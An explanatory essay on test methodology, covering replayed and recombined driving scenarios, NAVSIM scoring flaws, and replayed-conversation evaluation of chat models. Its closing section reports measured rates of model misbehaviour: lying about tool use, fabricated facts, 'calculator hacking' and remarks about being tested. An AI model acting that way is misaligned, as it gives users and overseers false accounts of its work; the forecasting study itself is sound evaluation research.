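In the traditional form of crossover, two scenarios exchange whole vehicles. If one contains a lorry that brakes and the other a car that cuts in, their offspring may contain both. AV-Fuzzer, a tool from 2020, works this way, and *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) still builds on its search. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that the method assumes that combining parts of two dangerous scenarios produces a more dangerous one. This assumption is only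 a rule of thumb, since the lorry may brake long before the car arrives, making the offspring less dangerous than either parent.

*SCENORITA* (Huai, Almanee and colleagues, 2023) recombines smaller parts. Its tool, scenoRITA, tests Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The tool starts from randomly generated road users instead of recorded ones, but a tester could apply the same operations to recordings. It describes each road user by nine values: an identifier, a starting point, a destination, length, width, height, speed, type, and whether it moves at all. A scenario lasts up to 30 seconds and includes the tested car and 10 to 30 of these road users. Each generation has 30 scenarios.

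Crossover in scenoRITA swaps values between two road users in the same scenario, with a probability of 0.8. The program picks two random points in the list of nine values and exchanges the values between those points, so a car may get a cyclist's destination and length. Mutation replaces a single value with a probability of 0.2. Whole road users join or leave a scenario with a probability of 0.1 each.

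These exchanges can produce nonsense, such as a pedestrian moving at 50 km/h. The program therefore replaces any value outside its permitted range with a random one inside it. Pedestrians may move at 4.5 to 10.5 km/h, bicycles at 6 to 30 and vehicles at 8 to 110. Vehicles must be 4 to 14.5 metres long, 1.5 to 2.5 wide and 1.5 to 4.7 high. Start and destination must lie on the map, with a legal route between them.

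The ranges allow unrealistic vehicles and exclude some realistic pedestrians. Because the program checks each value separately, a vehicle 14.5 metres long, 1.5 wide and 1.5 high would pass, although nothing like it is on the road. The lower limit for pedestrian speed is the *average* walking speed, so a moving pedestrian in scenoRITA is never slower than average. That leaves out many elderly people, who take longest to cross a road.

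After exchanging starting points and destinations, the program can't reuse the old paths, so it computes a new route along the lanes with the sort of path-finding algorithm that Apollo uses. Standard steering and speed controllers then move each vehicle along its route, which keeps it on the road and its movements smooth. However, the program computes these movements before the test begins, so the vehicles, like replayed ones, don't react to the tested car.

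The search uses five fitness functions, which reward road users that come close to the tested car or make it speed, straddle two lanes for a long time, accelerate sharply, or brake sharply. A collision does not count against Apollo if the other road user was on a lane marking at the time or hit the car from behind.

In runs of up to twelve hours on four Californian maps, with five runs per map, scenoRITA found 1,146 distinct violations, of which 565 were slow lane changes and only 62 were collisions. On the maps the tools shared, it found 431 violations against 7 for AV-Fuzzer, and 305 against 37 for AutoFuzz. The second comparison is uneven because AutoFuzz could not run for longer than an hour at a time. AutoFuzz found its 37 violations in about five hours, which is a higher hourly rate than scenoRITA's 305 in 60 hours, although new violations become harder to find as a run goes on.

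At least some of the collisions show real faults. In one, Apollo was driving at 30 km/h, seven metres behind a car doing 12 km/h. It wrongly predicted that the car would leave the road, so it didn't slow down. The paper calculates that Apollo needed to brake at 4.92 m/s² to avoid the crash, but that figure treats the car in front as stationary. With the car's movement included, 1.8 m/s² would have been enough, so a competent driver would easily have avoided the crash.

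### A handover that comes too late

Even when every vehicle moves realistically, the automated driver may take control of the tested car too late to affect the outcome. In the earlier motorway example, the tested car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the vehicle in front at 20. Suppose both can brake at 6.5 metres per second squared and the automated driver needs half a second to respond.

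If the handover comes just as the vehicle in front starts braking 40 metres ahead, that vehicle travels another 30.8 metres before it stops, which leaves the tested car 70.8 metres to stop. The tested car needs 84.2 metres, 15 to respond and 69.2 to brake, so it hits the vehicle in front at about 48 km/h.

If the driving system takes over one second earlier, when the gap is 50 metres, it slows gently at 3 metres per second squared until the vehicle in front brakes. By then it is travelling at 27 metres per second with a gap of 41.5 metres, and it stops with less than three metres to spare. If it takes over two seconds earlier, it stops with 20 metres to spare. The traffic and the driving system are the same in all three tests, so the result depends only on where the tester cut the recording.

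*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to generate collision scenarios, has a simple test for such cases. It labels a collision avoidable if, at some sampled moment beforehand, the tested car had at least five metres of space to the side, or more space ahead than

d_stop = v² / 2a + 1.5

with a = 6.5 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second, d_stop is 70.7 metres. The rule treats whatever is in front as a wall, so it is stricter than the calculation above.

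When a recombined test has a recorded prefix, the tester can apply this rule only from the handover onward. The human driver had more than 70.7 metres of space until about three seconds before the handover. If the sampled period includes that earlier time, the crash counts as avoidable under the rule, even though only the human driver could have avoided it.

### Traffic that reacts

To stop replayed vehicles from driving into the tested car, testers give them a driver model. One of the best known is the *Intelligent Driver Model*, which Li and colleagues use. It computes a vehicle's acceleration from its speed v, the speed v₀ it would like to drive at, the gap g to the vehicle in front, and the rate Δv at which that gap is closing:

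a = a_max [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/g)²]

s* = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv / (2√(a_max·b)))

The first two terms in the brackets make the vehicle accelerate towards its preferred speed, and the third makes it brake when the gap is smaller than the desired gap s*. In AETHER, the minimum gap s₀ is 2.5 metres, the time headway T is 1.2 seconds, the maximum acceleration a_max is 2 metres per second squared, and the comfortable braking rate b is 3 metres per second squared.

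This prevents the rear-end crash in the motorway example, but the follower now behaves oddly from the start. At 30 metres per second, the formula gives it a desired gap of 2.5 + 36 = 38.5 metres, and the actual gap is only 30 metres. If its preferred speed is also 30 metres per second, it brakes at 3.3 metres per second squared before the tested car has done anything, even though the recorded driver accepted that gap. Li and colleagues avoid this between recorded vehicles by having them ignore each other while both are within a metre of their recorded positions, but this exemption does not cover the tested car.

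The formula also produces excessive braking when someone cuts in. If a vehicle is driving at its preferred speed of 20 metres per second and a car moves in five metres ahead at the same speed, the formula gives a deceleration of 56 metres per second squared. That is about seven times what tyres can deliver on dry asphalt, so a programmer has to cap it.

In most other respects the modelled driver is too good. It is never distracted, so it avoids crashes that real followers would sometimes cause, even when the tested car brakes erratically. The real number of blameless collisions probably lies between the 195 under replay and the 9 with reactive traffic. The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested whether its reactive traffic matches real driving. Results also depend heavily on the choice of traffic. When Li and colleagues replaced their traffic with three simple model-driven vehicles, about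 half of the episodes changed from collision to no collision or the reverse, compared with 5 to 6% between repeated runs of the full system. The replacement changed the density of traffic as well as its behaviour.

### Leaving the replay only when necessary

*Adaptive replay-to-sim* aims to keep as much of the recorded behaviour as possible. The test begins as an ordinary log replay, and the simulator measures how far the tested car departs from the recorded car's path. Once the distance passes a threshold, driver models take control of the other road users.

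Whether this works depends on the threshold. In the motorway example, the tested car brakes gently and the follower is 30 metres behind. If the follower responds at once, it can avoid a crash by braking at 1.5 metres per second squared with a threshold of five metres, or 4.9 with a threshold of 20 metres. With 25 metres it would need 10, which is more than its tyres can manage, so the switch comes too late. A very small threshold has the opposite problem, because the test leaves the recording almost immediately and the rest is ordinary simulation.

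The switch from the recording to the model is also a join, and it carries over the car's position and speed but not the driver's intentions. If the recorded driver was about to change lanes, the model has no information about that and keeps the car in its lane.

AETHER makes the switch separately for each vehicle. A recorded vehicle follows its original path and speed until the tested car or another vehicle blocks its way, and then the Intelligent Driver Model makes it brake. Once the way is clear, it drives up to 3 metres per second faster than it did in the recording until it is back on its recorded schedule. Real drivers have no such schedule, so this is another small departure from realistic behaviour. Recorded pedestrians don't react in the comparison of the four planners.

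Camera images get worse the further the car is from the recorded route, so Li and colleagues apply a similar threshold to them. They trust a simulation step only if the car is within two or three metres of the route, depending on the planner, and within ten degrees of its direction. For two of the planners, they used a third planner's limit instead of measuring one. In reactive traffic, 64% of the collisions that were the planner's fault happened in trusted steps. A bad image might have caused the others.

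### A good test for one car and a useless one for another

A realistic recorded situation can still fail to expose the fault a tester is looking for. Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2020), in *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea*, showed this with a lane change behind another car. They built three versions of one driving system. System A plans to keep a time gap of 0.5 seconds, which is too short. System B keeps 1.2 seconds. System C is the same as B but adjusts its speed more slowly, as an engineer might want for passenger comfort.

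For each system, they ran an evolutionary search of 400 simulations over the speeds, starting times and positions of the two cars. They kept the scenario in which the system violated its safety distance most or, if it never did, came closest to violating it. They then tested all three systems on each of the three scenarios. The table gives the smallest distance, in metres, before a violation. Negative numbers are violations.

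| Scenario found for | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | −14.0 | 5.6 | −3.1 |
| System B | 2.6 | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| System C | 20.2 | 20.5 | −4.2 |

System C has a violation of 4.2 metres in the scenario that is hardest for it. System A passes the same scenario with 20 metres to spare, although it has the worst fault of the three. A tester who had only that scenario would conclude that A was safer than C.

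These scenarios came from a search, but Hauer and colleagues argue that recordings have the same weakness. A recorded near miss was critical for the car that made the recording, but another car may brake a little earlier and never get into difficulty. In a more complicated situation, that car might not change lanes at all, so the test would not show how it handles lane changes.

This counterexample proves that reuse can fail, but not how often. The table also gives some support for reuse, since the scenario found for A exposes the fault in C too. Hauer and colleagues accept reuse where an engineer can show that the system's driving behaviour has not changed. Otherwise they recommend keeping the general situation, with its ranges of speeds and positions, and searching it again for each new version. Recordings are still useful for setting those ranges.

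### How many of the failures are real?

When a search produces hundreds of crashes, they may be due to faults in the tested car or to other vehicles running into it. Li, Sifakis and colleagues collected figures from several studies that examined who caused the crashes. The table adds figures from Huai and colleagues' rerun of AV-Fuzzer.

| How the test generated traffic | Crashes | Not the tested car's fault |
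|---|---|---|
| Random starts, constant speeds | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| AV-Fuzzer, rerun | 190 | 190 (100%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| Random starts, CARLA Leaderboard | 104 | 25 (24%) |
| Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning | 256 to 290 | 5.9 to 36.7% |

In the AV-Fuzzer rerun, other vehicles hit the tested car from behind in 69 cases and changed lanes recklessly in the remaining 121. In the other analysis of AV-Fuzzer, people reviewed the crashes by hand and blamed the tested car for about a fifth of them. The two counts may differ partly because the analyses used different rules for assigning fault, so the percentages in the table are only roughly comparable. Even so, the number of crashes is clearly almost meaningless without an analysis of their causes.

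Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, checked whether such crashes recur when a test is repeated. They ran eight scenario generators, including AV-Fuzzer and scenoRITA, on Apollo and got 6,158 scenarios with 658 collisions. They then repeated every scenario nine times. Each round reproduced between 86 and 91% of the collisions, but only 471 of the 658, or 72%, occurred every time.

The variation comes from small differences in the timing of messages between Apollo's modules. Separate programs locate the car, predict traffic and plan a path, and the timing affects which messages the planner has when it makes a decision. In one scenario, Apollo cut in front of a car waiting at a red light and hit it in 4 of 20 runs, but stopped safely behind it in the other 16. Crashing in a fifth of runs is a serious fault, so the crash isn't a false alarm even though it doesn't happen every time.

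DeFT makes these failures repeatable by recording the messages and reconstructing what the planner received at each step. Because the planner always produces the same path from the same input, Huai, Chen and colleagues were able to reproduce the faulty plans behind all 658 collisions. However, the method has the weakness of any open-loop test when it is used on a new planner. The new planner passes if it no longer produces the old faulty path, even when its new path is just as bad.

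Repeatability also doesn't show that a test is fair, since a replayed car that rams the tested car will do so every time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) calls a failure valid if it occurs in three different simulators. This is a good way to find crashes caused by a defect in one simulator, but it doesn't rule out unfair tests, because a vehicle that cuts in without leaving enough room does so in all three.

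Studies that do measure fairness get widely varying results. In *Teach-to-Crash*, the share of collisions labelled avoidable was 40% with the CARLA simulator's built-in autopilot and 84% with a neural-network driver in the same setup. The generator in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) searches for crashes that the tested car could have prevented. The paper judged the results by three reference models of competent driving, under which the tested car was responsible for 80, 89 and 97% of the collisions. The car was responsible under all three models in 74% of collisions, and 2% were unpreventable under all three. For the remaining 24%, the result depends on which reference model is used.

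## Can prepared synthetic scenes replace step-by-step driving simulation?

A closed-loop test of a camera-based driving system is slow because the simulator must draw new images after every move the car makes. At ten steps per second, an eight-second scene takes 80 steps that must run one after another. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) proposes drawing the images beforehand. The method tests the planner, which is the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path. It scores the planner on a real recorded scene, then on about a dozen synthetic scenes that place the car where it might have been four seconds later. Version 2 of the NAVSIM benchmark uses this method.

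In the first stage, the planner receives recorded camera images, the car's recent motion and a command such as "left" or "straight". It returns a path for the next four seconds, and the simulator follows that path to the end without calling the planner again. Other vehicles can brake for the tested car, unlike in version 1, but pedestrians repeat their recorded movements.

The score for each scene lies between 0 and 1:

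score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The first four terms penalize collisions that are the car's fault (NC), leaving the drivable area (DAC), driving against traffic (DDC) and running a red light (TLC). A zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. The terms in brackets measure progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK), smooth continuation of the car's earlier motion (HC) and consistency between successive plans (EC).

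### How a synthetic scene gets its past

The second-stage scenes are recombined test cases. The road comes from one recording, the car's recent motion comes from another, and the images come from a 3D reconstruction of the scene.

Cao and colleagues choose the start points before they test any planner. They sample around the position the human driver reached after four seconds, every 0.5 metres to either side, up to 2 metres, and every 5 metres along the road. The range along the road runs from the shortest distance in which the car could have stopped to the furthest it could have travelled in those four seconds, with acceleration and braking limited to 4 metres per second squared. For a car that starts at 10 metres per second, the range is 12.5 to 72 metres. A full grid would have more than 100 points, but in practice a scene has at most about 20.

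Each start point needs a heading and a motion history, because planners take the car's recent movement as an input. The procedure finds the nearest trajectory in a dataset of human driving and copies its history. It discards a candidate that differs from the human driver in the original scene by more than 1.0 metre per second in speed, 1.0 metre per second squared in acceleration or 20 degrees in heading. It then removes start points that violate any of the four penalty rules, and drops the scene if fewer than five remain.

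These thresholds keep the borrowed history close to the human's driving, but that history may not resemble any driving that could have led to the start point. Suppose the human held a steady 10 metres per second. To reach the 72-metre point in four seconds, a car would have to accelerate from that speed all the way, and it would arrive at 26 metres per second. If that point passes the filters, the car in the borrowed history arrives at between 9 and 11 metres per second. A car could well be there at that speed, so the situation is reachable, but not as a continuation of the first stage.

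A start point may also be unfair, because even one that breaks no rule may leave too little room to avoid a crash a second later.

The images come from *3D Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as a cloud of small translucent blobs and can draw it from new viewpoints. Preparing one scene takes an hour or two of computing. Cao and colleagues report in their supplementary material that they removed recordings with lens flare, water on the camera or reflective wet roads, because these spoil the reconstruction. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about driving in the rain.

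Cao and colleagues tested whether synthetic images themselves cause failures by giving synthetic copies of the first-stage views to a planner trained only on real images. The planner got worse at labelling roads and vehicles (from 46.0 to 37.6 on a standard overlap measure), but its driving score hardly changed, from 62.3 to 61.0 out of 100. On the second-stage scenes, the driving score dropped to 44.2 while the labelling stayed about the same. They conclude that the planner has trouble with the unfamiliar positions and not with the synthetic images. That seems right about the images, but the second-stage scenes also have borrowed histories, and the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the unfamiliar positions.

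### Weighting by distance

A planner that stays in the middle of its lane should not lose many points for failing two metres to the side. Each second-stage score sᵢ therefore gets a weight that depends on the distance dᵢ between its start point and the place where the planner's first path ended:

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

s₂ = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The final score is s₁ × s₂, where s₁ is the score from the first stage. The default variance σ² is 0.1. With start points 0, 0.5 and 1 metre from the planner's endpoint, the weights are:

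| Distance | wᵢ | Share of s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 | 77.3% |
| 0.5 m | 0.287 | 22.2% |
| 1 m | 0.007 | 0.5% |

If the planner scores 0.9 at the nearest point, crashes at the second and scores 1 at the third, s₂ is 0.70. With a first-stage score of 0.9, the final score is 0.63.

The same formula works differently along the road, where the start points are 5 metres apart. A planner that stops 2 metres short of one start point and 3 metres past another gets almost all of its second-stage score from the nearer one. That point's raw weight is about two in a billion, but dividing by the sum of the weights raises it to nearly 100%. The final score therefore doesn't show that the nearest start point was 2 metres away. As with any approximate join, how much this matters depends on whether small differences grow or shrink as the car drives on.

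The distance also accounts only for position. A planner could start at 10 metres per second, accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for 1.2 seconds and then brake at the same rate for 2.8 seconds. It would end up within half a metre of where a constant speed would have taken it, but travelling at 6.8 metres per second. The second stage resets it to roughly the human's speed. If that is 10 metres per second, the car needs 6.3 metres to stop under full braking instead of 2.9, so a planner that had already slowed down for a queue may still crash into it.

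### What a correlation of 0.89 establishes

Cao and colleagues validated the method against nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator. They ran 83 planners (37 rule-based and 46 learned) on 244 initial and 4,164 synthetic observations, and compared the scores with those from eight-second closed-loop runs. The correlation was 0.89, or 0.83 with only one stage.

Most of this improvement seems to come from including displaced scenes at all, rather than from weighting them by distance. The share of variance explained (R²) was about 0.7 with one stage, 0.77 with a plain average of the second-stage scores, and 0.80 with the distance weights. The correlation stayed above 0.85 with only a quarter of the synthetic scenes.

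The 83 planners received the true positions of all road users instead of camera images, as nuPlan's closed-loop runs require. So the correlation supports the choice of start points and the weighting, but it does not test the artificial images. The comparison also left out traffic lights, lane keeping and consistency between plans, which nuPlan could not score in closed loop.

The planners ranged from ones that just keep a constant speed to some of the best rule-based systems, and planners that differ this much are easier to rank. Within each of the five families of planners, the correlations were still above 0.7. The ranking is less certain within a family, and a developer who compares two versions of the same system is making that kind of comparison.

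Even a perfect correlation would not establish the actual failure rate. Suppose three planners crash in 1, 2 and 3% of closed-loop runs and in 21, 22 and 23% of prepared scenes. The correlation is exactly 1, but the crash rates in prepared scenes are about 8 to 21 times as high. To convert one rate into the other, a tester needs results from both tests for the same scenarios. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses such pairs to estimate a true metric from a substitute that is easier to obtain, and the estimate's precision depends on how well the two agree from scenario to scenario. Agreement across planners doesn't guarantee agreement across scenarios, since a planner may fail equally often in both tests but in different scenarios.

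Scores in pseudo-simulation are lower than in closed loop. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the displaced start points, which expose failures that a planner might never encounter on its own course. Multiplying the scores of the two halves probably also contributes. A planner that breaks no rules and earns 0.9 for progress and comfort in each half gets 0.81 overall, although 0.9 would describe the full eight seconds better. On the public leaderboard in March 2026, the best planner was PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that receives the true positions of all road users. It scored 56.6 out of 100, which does not mean that it fails in 43% of ordinary drives.

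Safety testers care most about the collision component. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published single-stage scores from NAVSIM version 1 with closed-loop scores from the Bench2Drive benchmark. For eight planners, the overall rankings correlated at 0.90, but the collision component correlated at only 0.45 with the closed-loop score. SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision component, came fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but the scoring protocol they used counts slow driving separately, so the reason is unclear. Eight planners is also a very small sample, and their collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5.

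### Step-by-step simulation has become faster

The main argument for prepared scenes is that they require less computation than step-by-step simulation. With twelve synthetic scenes per real one, a planner produces 13 paths instead of 80, and it can produce them all in parallel.

Newer simulators weaken this argument. *FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro et al., 2026) skips the images and predicts the internal representation that the driving system would have computed from them. One step takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds, so the 80 steps of an eight-second scene would take three to five seconds, plus planning time. However, each driving system needs its own trained simulator. The validation also measured only how closely the driving system's outputs matched those it produces from real images, which doesn't show that the system crashes equally often.

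*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a simulator that generates images at each step, including views from places the recording car never visited. The simulator preserved the ranking of the driving policies tested in it, which is again evidence about their order, not their rates.

Prepared scenes still have a practical advantage for public comparisons, because every research group gets the same scenes and can submit its planner's paths to the leaderboard without handing over the planner. Step-by-step simulation is better for finding out what happens after a planner's own mistakes, because the car keeps the speed and history from its earlier driving.

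### When blind planners beat the human driver

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, audited NAVSIM v2.2 in August 2026 with two planners that receive no information about other road users. One, called Ignore-All, drives straight ahead, and the other follows the lanes of its route. On 12,146 real scenes, with only the first stage of scoring, both planners scored higher than a replay of the human driver, although any sensible score should put them well below it.

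| Planner | Affected installation | Faulty calculation bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore-All | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| Blind, follows route | 79.2 | 45.1 |
| Human replay | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| DiffusionDrive (learned) | 73.7 | 85.3 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 67.1 | 86.2 |

The explanation involves a rule that Cao and colleagues had introduced so that planners wouldn't lose points for driving as sensibly as a human. If the human driver scores zero on one component of the score in a scene, the planner automatically gets full marks for it. In one of their examples, a truck hides a traffic light that the dataset wrongly lists as red, so the human appears to run it. In another, the human passes safely but closely by a parked car in a narrow turn, which breaks the time-to-collision limit.

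The fault was in the calculation of speeds. NAVSIM discards the speeds in a planned path and recalculates them from the positions by solving a system of equations. With the software versions on the affected installation, the standard solving routine can return wildly wrong results. In one case that Wei and colleagues examined, it gave an initial speed of −491 metres per second, while an accurate solution of the same equations gave about 12.5. The simulated car then leaves the road and ends up kilometres away.

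The human's recorded path went through the same calculation, so the human also appeared to leave the road, and the rule waived the planner's failures. For Ignore-All, this changed more than 99.9% of the drivable-area, direction and lane-keeping checks from fail to pass. The collision check changed in only 2.4% of cases, because a car that far off the road rarely hits anyone.

Wei and colleagues then removed the rule and the fault one at a time. With the rule off and the fault still present, the human, PDM-Closed and Ignore-All all scored almost zero. With the rule on and the fault bypassed, the blind planners ranked last. On a smaller set of 450 scenes, each of three repairs eliminated the impossible paths and put Ignore-All last. The order held across the repairs, but the scores varied widely, from 12.5 to 45.7 for Ignore-All and from 62.8 to 98.8 for the human.

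Wei and colleagues could not determine how many published scores this fault affected, because they tested only one kind of processor and numerical library, and papers rarely list such details. A fresh installation that followed NAVSIM's public specification reproduced the fault in all 32 scenes of a diagnostic set, but those scenes were not a random sample.

The finding also doesn't show that the two-stage leaderboard is wrong. Rescoring one published two-stage submission gave 41.74 on a working installation, matching the reported 41.7, and 0.0 on the affected one, an error that is hard to overlook. The synthetic scenes have no human recording, so presumably nothing excused the impossible paths there.

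Cao and colleagues warned that the version of NumPy, a numerical software library, and the setting of the human rule could change the scores. They also discouraged single-stage results on this set of scenes, but researchers still publish them. *DriveWLA* (2026), a planner paper from October, reports them using a corrected version of the scorer that keeps the rule.

Even without the numerical fault, the rule passes many paths that failed a check. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines its effect on 103,288 training scenes, in which none of the human paths went wildly off course. For each scene, a program had scored 16,384 candidate paths, and planners learn from these scores. The rule applied in 12.2% of the scenes, mostly because the human had driven more than half a metre from the centre of the lane for over two seconds. In a typical scene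 of that kind, the rule turned 14,391 failures on the lane-keeping check into passes. Half of the excused paths strayed more than six metres from the centre line. Those that left the road still failed the drivable-area check, which the rule never overrode in this data.

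## Does an old conversation show how a new model will behave?

A recorded customer's messages, like a replayed car's movements, stay the same whatever the tested system does. Suppose the old agent in the parcel transcript offered to send a tracking link, and the customer replied, "Yes, please." A new model sends the link straight away and offers to file a complaint with the courier. If the tester then plays back the recorded reply, it will read as approval of a complaint the customer never asked for.

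The tester can avoid this by keeping the old agent's replies in the history, so every customer message still fits the reply before it. But then the new model never has to deal with the consequences of its own replies, just as a driving system in an open-loop test never has to recover from its own steering.

### When the next question no longer fits

Researchers in question answering ran into this problem before chat assistants were common. In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) studied QuAC, a collection of conversations in which one person asks about a text they can't see and another answers by quoting from it. In the standard test, a model answered the recorded questions in order, but the history contained the human's answers instead of its own. Li and colleagues put the model's own answers in the history, then checked 100 conversations with the best of their four models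 by hand. They found that 23% of the recorded questions had become invalid.

In 44% of the invalid questions, a pronoun or a phrase no longer referred to anything. In one recorded conversation, a person asked for the first song of the band Frenzal Rhomb, learned that it was "Punch in the Face", and then asked "How did it fare?" The new model had replied to the first question that it couldn't answer, so the "it" in the second referred to nothing. Another 39% didn't fit the conversation, such as a question about Billy Graham's mumps diagnosis when the model hadn't mentioned mumps.

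The remaining 17% are harder to notice, because the question still makes sense but its correct answer has changed. One person asked what happened after "this change in crew", meaning a musician's return to the band Testament. The model had instead mentioned a bassist leaving, so the question now referred to that departure. A grader using the recorded answer would mark a correct reply as wrong.

A better model doesn't necessarily solve this. Of the questions that referred to something no longer in the conversation, 40% followed a wrong answer and 37% followed a correct answer that differed from the recorded one.

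Li and colleagues tried to repair the questions automatically. They ran a program that works out what words like "it" refer to, once with the recorded answers and once with the model's. If the two results had no words in common, they flagged the question and replaced the pronoun with the name from the recording. In a manual check, 28% of the questions they flagged were fine, and they missed 28% of those they should have flagged. The repair can also give the model information it had failed to find, such as the name of the song.

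To find which kind of test came closest to real use, the researchers had people hold 1,446 live conversations with the four models and judge the answers. The automatic tests measure word overlap with the recorded answer, so only the models' ranking can be compared with the live results.

| Test | BERT | GraphFlow | HAM | ExCorD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded answers in the history (overlap) | 63.2 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
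| Model's own answers (overlap) | 54.6 | 49.6 | 57.2 | 61.2 |
| Model's own answers, questions repaired (overlap) | 54.5 | 48.2 | 57.3 | 61.9 |
| Live conversation (% correct) | 82.6 | 81.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

GraphFlow beats BERT when tested with the recorded answers but loses to it in live conversation. Using the models' own answers ranks them correctly even without repairs, and the repairs never change a score by more than 1.4 points. None of the automatic tests is very reliable on a single text. For every pair of models, the tests matched the human judges' choice of the better model on fewer than 70% of the texts.

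Even a perfect repair would leave the wrong mix of questions, because people ask different models different things. In the recordings, 20% of the questions had no answer in the text. In live conversations with three of the models, the share was about a third, since people who got poor answers had less to follow up. It was only 21% for GraphFlow, which rarely declined to answer and so always gave people something to ask about, whether or not its answers were right.

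### Stopping after one reply

Williams and colleagues avoid broken follow-ups by generating a single reply. No recorded message comes after it, so none can fail to fit. They call the method *Deployment Simulation*, and it has four steps:

1. Have the candidate model X write the next reply at random points in recent conversations with a released model Y.
2. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
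3. Fix the grading instructions and count the bad replies in each category. The resulting rate, r(X → Y), is the forecast.
4. After release, grade real conversations with X in the same way and compare their rate, r(X), with the forecast.

The last step makes this more than an ordinary test, because the forecast can turn out to be wrong. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. (All of these were the "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they reply.)

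The GPT-5.4 analysis covered 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results, but also included remarks in the model's reasoning that it was being tested. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies, and for these nine categories it could also read the model's reasoning.

### Direction of change

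The best-known result is about predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common with a new model. Among changes of at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for OpenAI's older test, the Challenging Prompts. The 13 cases come from three releases and include only disallowed content, because the older test doesn't cover the other categories. Across all tracked categories, the simulation was right for 84% of changes that large.

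This comparison is a little unfair to the Challenging Prompts. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test predicted no change. The simulation was right all three times, but on very little evidence. For GPT-5.4, it forecast a rise in extremism from 0.8 to 1.3 cases per 100,000 replies. If each sample contained about 200,000 replies, that rise amounts to about one more flagged reply.

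The 1.5-fold threshold also applies to the change observed after release, so a developer who has only the forecasts can't tell which of them belong to the reliable group. Without the threshold, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

### Forecasting the rate itself

The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the actual rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so any method that separates common problems from rare ones will get a high correlation.

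A more demanding comparison is with the *previous-rate baseline*, which uses the rates observed for GPT-5.2 as the forecast for GPT-5.4. The table shows rates for six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
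| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, which no baseline could have done. But for harassment and fabricated facts, assuming no change would have been much more accurate than the simulation.

Williams and colleagues had registered in advance how they would score the forecasts. For a forecast rate p, and K bad replies among N, the score is

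−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse than the baseline's (p = 0.66 in a one-sided test of whether it was better). Among categories that changed at least 1.5-fold it had the smaller error in 8 of 11, and among the others in only 3 of 9. Many rates hardly changed between the two models, and there the simulation's own errors were larger than the change it was supposed to detect.

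The average depends heavily on a few common categories, because being off by a given factor affects it more there. The simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded, but would have done clearly worse if lies about tools were excluded. The result is therefore closer to a draw than to a defeat for the simulation, but it does show that a developer shouldn't routinely replace last month's measured rates with simulated ones.

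Williams and colleagues first registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before they looked at the outcomes. Later they found two mistakes in the baseline figures. One gave GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the simulation look better than it was. Even with that mistake, the simulation's advantage over the previous-rate baseline was not significant (p = 0.20). Its advantage over the Challenging Prompts remained after the corrections (p = 0.047), but they no longer call that result confirmatory.

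### Another model's replies or a faulty test environment?

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was for a steep fall, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast value.

There are two possible explanations. The old conversations may have differed from those that people later had with GPT-5.4, or the simulation may have run the model under different conditions from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two with an extra simulation, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations from its own deployment. The total error is then a product:

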